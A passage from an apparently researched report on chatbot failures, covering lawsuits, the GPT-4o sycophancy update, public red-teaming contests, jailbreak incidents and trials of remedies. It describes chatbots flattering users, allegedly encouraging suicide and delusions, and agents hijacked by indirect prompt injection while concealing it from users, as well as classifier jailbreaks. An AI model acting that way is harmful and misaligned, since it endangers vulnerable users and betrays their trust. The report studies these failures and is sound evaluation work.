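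Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. He found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot, because a customer cannot know which parts of a company's website are accurate. The case is therefore a doubtful example of over-trust, especially as nobody established how often the chatbot was wrong.

Moffatt's case may not involve a language model. His conversation with the chatbot took place before ChatGPT's public release, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. *A Word of Caution*, from the law firm McMillan, says the ruling does not make clear whether the chatbot used AI at all. The case shows how a tribunal assigned responsibility for a chatbot's false statement, but it reveals little about why language models fail.

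### Lawsuits over suicides and delusions

The most serious allegations concern people who confided in a chatbot during a crisis. On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam that April. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) calls it the first suit of its kind against the company.

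The parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts and isolated him from people close to him. They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put continued engagement ahead of safety (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI answered in November 2025, calling the death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he first used it.

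Both sides' central claims could be true. A person can already be at risk and get worse because of a chatbot, and a long series of conversations can contain both good referrals and harmful replies. In the simulated conversations that Kirgis and colleagues studied on the ChatGPT website, ChatGPT-4o suggested outside help less and less after the early turns. A count of referrals does not show when they came or what the other replies contained.

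Other families have since sued. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI in California's state courts and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The order did not decide whether any of the allegations were true.

In a federal suit, the family of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, alleges that conversations with ChatGPT fed his delusions in the weeks before the deaths. OpenAI argued that the suit should not go ahead because of a separate state suit over the same deaths. Judge Richard Seeborg rejected that argument on 13 April 2026, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful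 death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he did so because the state proceedings would not resolve all the claims. The family still has to prove that ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

In an earlier suit against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, a judge also let most of a family's claims proceed. The judge rejected the company's argument that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as free speech. At that stage, too, the judge had not yet weighed the evidence for the claims.

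In July 2026, a Californian with bipolar disorder alleged in a lawsuit that ChatGPT had driven him deeper into his delusions and encouraged a suicide attempt (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). In October, the legal organisation Tech Justice Law announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

The suits describe different problems. The Raines' allegation that a chatbot replaced family comes closest to anthropomorphism. The claims about delusions are closer to sycophancy, since the alleged harm came from a chatbot agreeing with what the user already believed. Another suit from October is mainly about over-trust. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that she died after ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medication that controlled her seizures, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly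 Tied To ChatGPT*. Someone could follow such a schedule without feeling attached to the chatbot.

Showing that a chatbot caused a death requires knowing what would have happened without it. Chat records can show what someone read and wrote, but not what they would have done if they had spent the evening alone, talked to a friend or searched the web instead. The timing is also ambiguous, because people may turn to a chatbot more as their condition worsens.

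Lawyers also choose which cases to bring, and they have reason to prefer those with the most disturbing transcripts. The number of suits is therefore a poor measure of how common such harm is, and developers' own estimates count warning signs rather than injuries. A verdict would decide only one case, based on the evidence in that case, and a settlement might leave it unclear whether the chatbot caused the harm.

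### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest documented case of tests missing a failure that users then encountered is an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which OpenAI began releasing on 24 April 2025 and finished releasing the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

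OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, the training system scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write replies like those that scored well. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

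Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them, so the ratings probably made the problem worse. Memory also increased sycophancy in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so in general.

Before release, the update went through several kinds of review:

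| Review | What it involved | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of tasks on mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality | Generally good results, including on behaviour |
| Small A/B test | Some users got the new model, and OpenAI compared their ratings and usage | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff talked with the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
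| Safety evaluations | Mostly harms that a malicious user might cause, plus high-stakes questions such as suicide | OpenAI does not list them among the checks that raised concern |

None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of its release process. Nobody had specifically asked the expert testers to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style.

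The update had good numbers, but a few people were uneasy about it. OpenAI released it because the users who had tried it responded well, and later called this decision "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, early use and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

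More realistic testing might not have prevented this. In the A/B test, real people asked their own questions in the real product, which benchmarks lack, but the results still supported the wrong conclusion. The test measured whether people liked the replies, and people can like a reply that misleads them, as the ratings of Claude conversations later showed.

The A/B test was also a poor check on the training, because both relied partly on thumbs-up ratings. A model that has learned to earn approval tends to do well on a test that counts approval, even if it has other faults. An independent check would have needed a different measure, such as how often the model agreed with a user's false statement.

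Users contributed to this failure mainly through their feedback, rather than by over-trusting the chatbot or treating it as a person. Training on their ratings led the model to agree with them, and their approval in the trial helped persuade OpenAI to release it. People who later received bad advice from the updated model may never have rated a reply themselves.

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its fuller account, the company promised to consider blocking a release over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when A/B results look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and planned to give expert testers' impressions more weight and let volunteers try some models early. It had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance,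 so it also promised to explain even small changes.

OpenAI wrote its account within days and called its explanation of the cause an early assessment. It published no test scores, so outsiders cannot check how much each training change mattered. The company also had an interest in presenting the failure as a gap in its tests that it could fix. Its admission that it overrode its own testers' doubts is more believable because it was embarrassing.

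Hindsight makes those doubts look more decisive than they were. OpenAI does not report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one update in 20 is seriously flawed, and that testers sense something wrong with 80% of the flawed updates and 20% of the good ones. Out of 100 updates, they would raise doubts about four flawed ones and 19 good ones, so only about 17% of their warnings would be correct. At those rates, a vague warning would be a good reason to delay a release for more testing, but a weak reason to abandon it.

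## Public contests and incidents of deliberate probing

OpenAI's safety tests before the April 2025 update mostly covered harms that a malicious user might cause, but they missed a fault that affected people using ChatGPT normally. Other chatbots have failed because people deliberately tried to make them fail.

### Who probes, and why

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models in the first two months after ChatGPT's release. They approached the people most active in online discussions of the subject and asked each to suggest others. The interviewees included professors, a professional security tester, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

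Most of the interviewees probed chatbots in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. Many were also worried about what the technology might do and wanted to show the public how easily its safeguards failed. Some were paid for the work or hoped to be hired for it, and many enjoyed the attention. One interviewee's comic post reached about 100,000 people.

The interviewees said they meant no harm, but Inie and colleagues acknowledge that people were unlikely to confess to anything illegal. They also studied only people who shared their results openly, which someone planning a fraud has no reason to do. The interviews therefore can't show what proportion of probers have harmful aims. The interviewees feared that others would use models for automated hacking, phone scams and personalised spam.

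*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with researchers who study red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. A common reason for starting this research was seeing users get round a chatbot's safeguards and post the conversations online. Others became interested through competitions, or wanted to check whether models met the requirements of the European Union's AI Act.

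Journalists and pranksters probe chatbots to get a story or entertain an audience. In one widely viewed video, a customer ordered 18,000 cups of water from Taco Bell's automated drive-through, according to the BBC's *Taco Bell rethinks AI drive-through after man orders 18,000 waters* (2025). Ordinary users can also start probing partway through a conversation, like the Oxford participant who seems to have withheld facts to test the chatbot's suggestions.

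Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed kept no organised record of what they had tried. As a result, the public sees the successful attempts but rarely learns how many failed.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt has a chance *p* of causing a failure, and the attempts are independent, then over *n* attempts:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a chatbot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each attempt, someone who asks a single question will almost certainly see nothing wrong. The chance of at least one failure is 63% over 1,000 attempts and 95% over 3,000.

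A chatbot that fails once in 1,000 attempts has a 74% chance of answering 300 test questions without a failure, so a test of ordinary size can easily miss a failure this rare.

| Chance of failure per attempt | Chance that a 300-question test finds nothing | Chance of at least one failure in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 99.996% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 10% |

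Testers who see no failures in 300 questions can be fairly confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. To be equally confident that it is below 1 in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 questions without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of question in the test.

Real probers do better than the formula predicts because their attempts are not independent. They read each reply, change what they try next, and share what works. The people Inie and colleagues interviewed swapped examples on Twitter, Reddit and Discord, and professional red teams built up their collections from what users had posted. If a posted example works half the time, someone who copies it has a 75% chance of succeeding within two tries, compared with about 63% for 1,000 independent attempts at 1 in 1,000.

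Sharing also helps developers, who can read the same posts and fix the problem. Inie and colleagues found that an attempt that works one day may fail the next, because companies keep updating their models.

### What the contests found

Gray Swan AI, a security company, has run two large public contests with the support of AI developers and government institutes. In the spring 2025 contest, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made AI agents break their rules in about 3.4% of 1.8 million attempts. In a later contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 464 people succeeded in 8,648 of 271,588 attempts, or about 3.2%.

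Despite the similar totals, the success rate in the later contest ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across 13 models. If attempts were independent, a contestant would need eight attempts for an even chance of success against the weakest model and about 140 against the strongest.

The success rate also depends on what the organisers count, so the same contest can have a reported rate of 3% or 13%. The 12.7% rate in the 2025 paper is the number of successes divided by the number of user sessions, each of which could contain many attempts. In the later contest, people could try something several times before submitting it for judging, and 12.8% of submissions succeeded.

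Successes in the later contest rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so the success rate stayed about the same. Contestants may still have become more skilled, because they could switch models or tasks whenever they liked and may have taken on harder targets as they improved.

The 2025 contest gives clearer evidence that sharing attacks helps people repeat them. Its organisers selected successful attempts and replayed them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. With one try at each forbidden behaviour, they produced 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten tries, they produced nearly all of them in most models. The organisers had chosen high-quality examples, so a random post from the internet would probably work less often.

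Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on how vulnerable the agents are to a single attack, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen. Contestants could see the whole conversation they were trying to disrupt, which real attackers usually cannot.

### Tay and Bing

In March 2016, before today's large language models existed, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Within 24 hours, a group of users had exploited a weakness in it. Tay posted offensive messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

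Microsoft said that before releasing Tay it had built in a lot of filtering, run extensive studies with varied groups of users and stress-tested the chatbot under a range of conditions. But it said the stress tests were meant "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience." Testers with that aim are unlikely to behave like a group working together to make the chatbot unpleasant.

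In February 2023, Microsoft gave selected people in more than 169 countries early access to a chatbot in its Bing search engine. A week later, it reported in *The new Bing & Edge* that 71% of the ratings for AI-powered answers were positive. But in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone the company had not intended. According to GeekWire, New York Times columnist Kevin Roose wrote that one conversation had unsettled him so much that he couldn't sleep.

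Microsoft presented the preview as part of the testing, which it said "can't be done solely in the lab." It had not fully foreseen that people would use a search engine's chatbot for social entertainment. Some had talked to it for two hours. The company thought most users would never see the problem, because producing it took a lot of prompting.

Deliberate probing explains only part of the problem. Microsoft gave two causes: the model tended to match the tone of the user's messages, and very long sessions could confuse it about which question it was answering. A prober can exploit the first, but the second could affect anyone having a long chat.

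Microsoft soon limited sessions to five questions and replies, noting in a second post that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Trouble could start after 15 questions, which make 30 messages with their replies, so the share of conversations long enough to cause it was at least 1% and probably higher.

### The car dealer and the parcel firm

In December 2023, Chris White, a musician and software engineer, was looking at cars on the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California. He noticed that its chatbot used ChatGPT and, to see how general the chatbot was, asked it to write some code, which it did. White posted screenshots, which spread to other sites, and other people joined in, as Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) recounts. One person got the chatbot to agree to sell a car for $1, though the agreement was not legally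 binding.

Fullpath, which supplied the chatbot, quickly shut it down on that dealer's site. Its chief executive then gave a count of the failed attempts, which is rarely available for probing incidents. According to Horwitz (2023), in *What Really Happened When Fullpath’s ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral*, people made 3,000 attempts to get the chatbot to say silly things, 99% of which failed, and hundreds of further attempts to hack it, all of which failed.

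Horwitz was defending his product in a post that also offered dealers a free trial. But Business Insider reviewed some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot had often refused. His figures are also consistent with the story going viral, since 1% of 3,000 attempts is about 30 successes and a handful of screenshots was enough.

At a failure rate of 1%, trying 300 requests of the same kind before launch would have given Fullpath a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. White's request had nothing to do with cars and the chatbot still answered it, so a few off-topic questions might have been enough. Horwitz did not describe Fullpath's tests before launch, but said the company had since added measures against such attempts.

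A month later, Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, tried to trace a missing parcel through the delivery firm DPD's chatbot. He found it "utterly useless at answering any queries", but when he asked, it swore at him and wrote a poem criticising the company. One of his posts had 800,000 views in 24 hours, according to the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*.

DPD disabled the AI part of the chatbot, which it said had worked successfully for a number of years. It blamed an error after a system update the day before. If so, the update changed a system that had been tested through years of use. DPD did not say what it had checked before releasing the update. Silicon UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears At Customer* reports that Beauchamp "easily" convinced the chatbot to swear.

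### A shop in a newsroom

The best-documented recent case is a small shop that Anthropic set up in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how a version of Claude, called Claudius, ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers by chat. In the first phase, staff talked it into selling goods at a substantial loss.

For the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius newer models, better tools and a second AI agent as its manager. Claudius became much better at honest business, reliably finding products and setting profitable prices. Staff who tried could still manipulate it, and Anthropic had added no new defences designed to stop them.

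After many months, the staff's interest in tricking Claudius faded, so Anthropic offered the shop to reporters at The Wall Street Journal. The reporters began with the older version in mid-November 2025. It followed its rules while only a few people could message it. Once nearly 70 journalists had access, it gave away almost all its stock within days and ended up more than $1,000 in the red. It gave in to one reporter only after they had exchanged more than 140 messages over several hours. The newer version resisted for a while, then also made everything free.

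Anthropic's own staff had found many of the same problems, so its testing had not missed this weakness. The newspaper's Joanna Stern called the result a disaster, while Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, saw a list of things to fix. Graham also said that the model in the shop had fewer safeguards than the one Claude's users get. Still, the experiment shows that an AI shopkeeper can improve a great deal with honest customers and remain easy to exploit. A benchmark that simulated only honest customers would have shown the improvement but not the weakness.

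### How common probing is

Published figures allow only a rough estimate of how much ordinary traffic consists of probing. Potts and Sudhof excluded WildChat conversations tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable from their study of invisible failures. In the first version of their paper, this removed about 25% of the conversations, leaving 196,704 of 261,792.

Some of these conversations were requests for sexual content, and others were too unclear to classify, so the share of probing must be well below 25% unless many probes went untagged. If the three groups were the same size, which is only a guess, probing would make up about 8%. WildChat's free, anonymous access may also have attracted more probers than a shop's chatbot would.

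Probing also comes in bursts, so a yearly average can misrepresent it. Fullpath's chatbots handled thousands of conversations a day across several hundred dealers, or roughly ten per dealer, so most of the messages the Watsonville chatbot received during the weekend it went viral must have come from people with no interest in buying a car. In Anthropic's office, probing declined as the novelty wore off.

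Viral videos are a poor guide to how common pranks are. Taco Bell's system had handled about 2 million orders by the time the water prank spread, according to United Nations University's *A Bold Leap into AI and a Quick Course Correction*. Nobody knows how many other customers played pranks without filming them. Some of the mocking videos showed errors rather than pranks, including one in which the system kept asking an increasingly angry man to add drinks to his order.

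Even if 8% of conversations were probes, as guessed, probing would have little effect on the average conversation. Suppose each probe consists of five independent attempts, and each attempt succeeds 3.4% of the time, as in the 2025 contest. About 16% of probes would then succeed, or 1.3% of all conversations. The losses in the Oxford trial were many times larger than that.

### Whether a provoked output counts as a failure

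Horwitz argued that the dealer's chatbot had worked as designed, because "Real shoppers don't do this stuff". On this view, a reply that took someone hours to obtain is evidence of a weakness but doesn't show that the product fails in normal use. Someone Inie and colleagues interviewed made a similar point about a rude reply in a private chat: "you're the only person who sees it, who cares, right?"

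The same interviewee thought the output mattered once it reached somebody else, such as when people tricked a social media chatbot into insulting others. This argument applies to Tay, whose messages were public. *DPD AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism* (2024), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, counts the damage to DPD's reputation as harm, though the entry does not represent the OECD's official view. Embarrassing a company is less serious than harming a customer, and Beauchamp's inability to trace his parcel would count as a failure under any definition.

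A weakness that one person finds by deliberate probing may also hurt someone who was not looking for it. Inie and colleagues point out that a user who spends twenty messages getting a model to produce an offensive reply will hardly be shocked by it. But if the model reveals private information after twenty messages, the risk remains, because nobody can predict when it will do so again.

Sometimes the prober and the user are different people. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, contestants played outsiders trying to turn an agent against its user, who would have typed nothing unusual. In most of the tasks, an attempt succeeded only if the agent's reply gave the user no sign that anything had gone wrong. From the user's side, such a failure is hardly artificial, even though an attacker worked to cause it.

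How much probing reveals about a feature also depends on the feature's purpose. A car dealer's chatbot is meant to help people buy and repair cars, so a poem it writes about something else is weak evidence of how well it does that. Probing is more informative for a safeguard against cyberattacks, because its normal use is to stop people who are trying to get past it.

People can disagree about whether a safeguard failed. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with restrictions meant to prevent its use in cyberattacks. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, wrote that someone had bypassed them within days. According to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the demonstration did not bypass its safety classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. Both could be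 right if the model answered a request it should have refused and the classifiers were not built to catch that answer.

An earlier test of Anthropic's classifiers raised a similar question about scoring. Anthropic invited people to attack a prototype, and 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total trying. It counted a success only if a single method produced detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody managed that. Willison (2025) objected that a method that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed a worrying gap.

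Anthropic then opened a version with eight questions to the public for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions, and four teams won a total of $55,000, one of them for a single method that worked on every question, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Dividing the number of winning teams by the number of interactions gives a tiny failure rate, but it leaves out everyone who got an answer to only one forbidden question, and one answer might be all that someone with a harmful aim needs.

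## Trials of ways to prevent these failures

Anthropic built its classifiers to stop people from deliberately making a chatbot fail. Researchers have also tested remedies for unintended failures, including warnings for users who trust a chatbot too much and follow-up questions when a user hasn't given enough information.

These trials are also evidence about causes. If researchers remove only a supposed cause and people then make fewer mistakes, the result supports that explanation. A failed remedy is harder to interpret. For example, a warning may make no difference because over-trust was not the problem or because people did not read it.

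A good remedy for over-trust makes people reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. Payment and feedback did this in Shaw and Nave's experiment, but a company can rarely tell users immediately whether an answer was right, let alone pay them for spotting errors.

### More detailed warnings

Many chatbots display a line such as "AI can make mistakes". In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether more specific messages about health advice work better. They randomly assigned 500 US adults to five groups. One group saw only the standard line. The other four first read cards, each describing a risk with an example of a bad reply. Two of these groups read about general risks and two about risks specific to health. Within each pair, one group also read how language models work and why that leads to errors. Everyone then viewed the same five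 prepared conversations about health.

Average trust in AI for health information was 3.13 out of 5 with the standard line and 2.73 with the cards. Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones, while explaining how models work made no significant difference. The cards did not make people more confident in deciding when to rely on a chatbot (3.97 with the standard line and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could be due to chance).

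Among people who saw only the standard line, those who knew least about language models trusted them most. The cards lowered trust most among people who knew little, which suggests that some over-trust comes from not knowing how chatbots fail. Many participants wrote afterwards that they should verify important information, but few wrote what they would check or how.

The experiment did not measure whether people acted on right or wrong answers. People with less trust may reject good advice as well as bad, and the Oxford participants already failed to use much of what the chatbots got right. People who have just read about a series of AI failures may also report low trust because they think it is the expected answer. The flat confidence rating is not necessarily a bad result, since people who realise that a decision is difficult have reason to be less sure of it.

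Evidence is mixed on whether the standard warning about chatbot mistakes works. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which the warning failed. However, *PaperTrail* (2026) cites earlier research in which simple disclaimers that stayed on the screen could be effective.

A warning may also create doubt without changing what people do. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which 77 people used a model that researchers had supplied with plausible misinformation. The people who relied most on the model sometimes hesitated over a false statement but then accepted it.

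### Showing how sure the model is

A general warning applies equally to every answer, so it cannot help readers decide which ones to doubt, but a chatbot that expresses uncertainty about a particular answer might. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an encouraging early study by Kim and colleagues (2024), in which replies beginning "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers. The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective.

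In another early study, cited by Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) in *When Should I Trust This?*, highlighting the uncertain parts of a reply reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more correct replies.

Villavicencio and colleagues ran a newer trial that scored people's decisions. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with two possible answers and a reply written in advance by GPT-4o-mini. Four of the replies were right and four were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no measure of uncertainty, and the other three each saw one in a different form.

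| What people saw | Agreed with a right reply | Agreed with a wrong reply | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score for the whole reply | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| A score for each step of the reasoning | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly changed how many questions people answered correctly. With two possible answers and equal numbers of right and wrong replies, the arithmetic is:

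accuracy = ½ × (agreement with right replies) + ½ × (1 − agreement with wrong replies)

A display therefore helps only if it lowers agreement with wrong replies more than agreement with right ones. Highlighting words raised agreement with wrong replies by 5.9 percentage points and with right replies by 5.6, so the gain and the loss almost cancelled out.

Scoring each step of the reasoning also discouraged people from clicking links and searching the web. They clicked links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% when they saw no uncertainty information. Studying the scores may have felt like a form of checking.

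Accurate information about uncertainty may still be useful, since the researchers used common ways of estimating it and did not select replies for which the estimates were good. Models are often overconfident when they are wrong, and a reassuring score on a wrong answer makes the problem worse. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, rewording explanations to match the model's confidence did help people estimate the chance that an answer was right, but such estimates are easier to shift than decisions.

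In an experiment published in October 2026, Warren and colleagues tested the effect of confidence signals that they assigned regardless of whether a chatbot's reply was right. In June 2025, they showed each of 5,151 US adults a screenshot of one reply, about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half of the prepared replies were wrong, and the wrong one about the drug gave a starting dose five times too high. Some participants saw a label, a percentage or wording that signalled high or low confidence.

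Among these participants, replies marked as high-confidence averaged 3.77 out of 5 for perceived accuracy, and those marked as low-confidence averaged 3.62. Correct replies also averaged 3.77, and incorrect ones 3.62. The confidence label carried no information, yet it affected people's ratings about as much as whether the reply was correct. Both effects were small, and participants rated the replies without having to make any decisions.

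People also interpret confidence scores differently. In interviews with eight chatbot users, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she would not need to.

Links to sources may be better than confidence scores at helping people rely on right answers and not wrong ones. In another study by Kim and colleagues, summarised in *PaperTrail*, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources they could check reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones. This suggests that people accept some errors because checking is difficult, not only because they are unwilling to doubt the chatbot.

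### Asking for missing information

Developers can make a chatbot ask for facts that users leave out. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes four studies of a Google chatbot designed to do this, with 163 people who brought their own health questions.

In the first study, eight of ten people preferred a version that asked questions for at least four turns over one that answered immediately. In the second, only one of ten directly answered the chatbot's questions. Its replies were long, and some people did not notice the questions or took them as something to think about. After a third study, the team put the answers in a separate column so that the questions stood out.

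In the fourth study, 130 people tried both the new chatbot and an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order. The new chatbot asked a specific clarifying question in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for the ordinary one. People found the new chatbot more helpful and better suited to their situation, but had no clear preference about which to use next time.

These outcomes are users' ratings and counts of what happened in the conversations, and nobody checked whether people reached the right conclusion. Breda and colleagues' later trial gives better evidence that questions improve the chatbot's diagnosis, though not users' decisions.

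A chatbot can ask a patient questions and still miss the important one. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) studied the "preformulation gap", their term for the difference between a patient's vague first message and a description that a clinician could use. In one of their four cases, a patient reports vomiting and suggests food poisoning. The patient mentions only later that they have diabetes and skipped an insulin injection, which could mean diabetic ketoacidosis.

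The researchers ran the cases on three models, with and without a short instruction to ask about urgent facts before giving advice, correct dangerous plans, recommend the right level of care and write a summary for a clinician. In most tests, the patient's messages followed a fixed script. In others, a simulated patient revealed medical facts only when the model asked for them, until a scripted message disclosed the danger.

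| Behaviour | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gave home-care advice before the patient had answered anything | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Corrected a dangerous plan | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Wrote a summary for a clinician | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Discovered the simulated patient's diabetes before the scripted message | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The instruction changed the order of the conversation but did not reliably bring out the decisive fact, that the patient had skipped insulin. All the models recognised the danger once the patient mentioned this, so they had the relevant medical knowledge. In another case, about a possible blood clot, every model learned of the patient's recent long car journey with or without the instruction.

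These results concern the models' behaviour, and no real patients took part. Each model handled each case only once per condition, so the counts cannot show how often such failures happen. The researchers did not rate how useful the summaries were, so the summaries mostly show that the models followed an instruction to write them.

Asking questions also spreads the facts over several messages, which can make models perform worse. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* cites research in which 15 leading models performed about 39% worse on average when the same instructions arrived over several turns.

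### When questions make people check less

Clarifying questions can also increase over-trust. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. Half of them first answered two questions from the chatbot about their preferences. Everyone then received one recommendation that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one requirement.

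| Recommendation | Accepted unchanged, no questions | Accepted unchanged, after questions |
|---|---|---|
| Met every requirement | 61% | 76% |
| Broke a requirement | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions read a recommendation for an average of 55 seconds before evaluating it, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They also felt that the chatbot understood them better, but their general trust in it did not differ significantly.

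People missed more errors in the parts of the decision that the chatbot had asked about. They accepted 60% of recommendations with an error in those parts and 43% of those with an error elsewhere. For example, the chatbot might ask whether someone wanted to install a lock themselves, then recommend one that suited this preference but would arrive after the deadline. People may have missed these errors because the topic felt settled, or because the recommendation visibly reflected what they had just said.

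The researchers kept the number of errors the same in both groups, but useful questions should reduce it. At these rates, the chatbot would have to make at least 25% fewer errors to prevent a rise in the number that people accept (39 ÷ 52 = 0.75). Questions may still be worthwhile if they reduce errors by less than that, because people also accept more of the good recommendations.

After the experiment, the researchers explained each error and asked people whether they had noticed it. People had accepted the faulty paragraph in 24% of the cases where they reported noticing the error, 90% where they had only suspected a problem, and 92% where they had noticed nothing. Their memories may be unreliable, especially after hearing the errors explained. But if vague suspicion has so little effect, a warning that creates nothing more will probably not help much.

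### Less human-like language

Few researchers have made a chatbot sound less human and then measured whether people accept fewer of its errors. Liao and Sundar came close when they compared conversational styles, but they included no true replies.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) tested messages about language models, not changes to how the models wrote. The messages had "nuanced effects" on reliance, which is weak support for any simple remedy. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) studied chatbot warmth and found that people who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. This finding compares people with different levels of trust, so it does not show that a colder tone would protect anyone.

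Some human-like language may help. In the 2024 study by Kim and colleagues, expressing doubt in the first person worked better than expressing it impersonally, and a rule that banned chatbots from using "I" could remove that benefit. Having a chatbot ask more questions to get missing information may also make it seem more human. Some people in Google's first study liked the questions because they felt like a real conversation, and one said that they made him a little more confident.

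### Testing with people, and watching after release

Developers could look for such side effects by testing chatbots with real users before release. Paying participants is cheap by the standards of AI development. Participants cost about £2,900 in total in the Oxford trial, and less than £600 for the 180 people in the trial by Zheng and colleagues. The bigger drawbacks are the demand on experts' time and the delay. The models in the Oxford trial were about two years old by the time the results appeared.

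Small trials can also miss real effects. In the trial by Zheng and colleagues, people reported noticing 50% of the errors without questions and 40% after them, but with 90 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance. Detecting rare harms takes far larger groups. If one chatbot seriously harmed one user in 1,000 and another harmed two, a trial would need about 23,500 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

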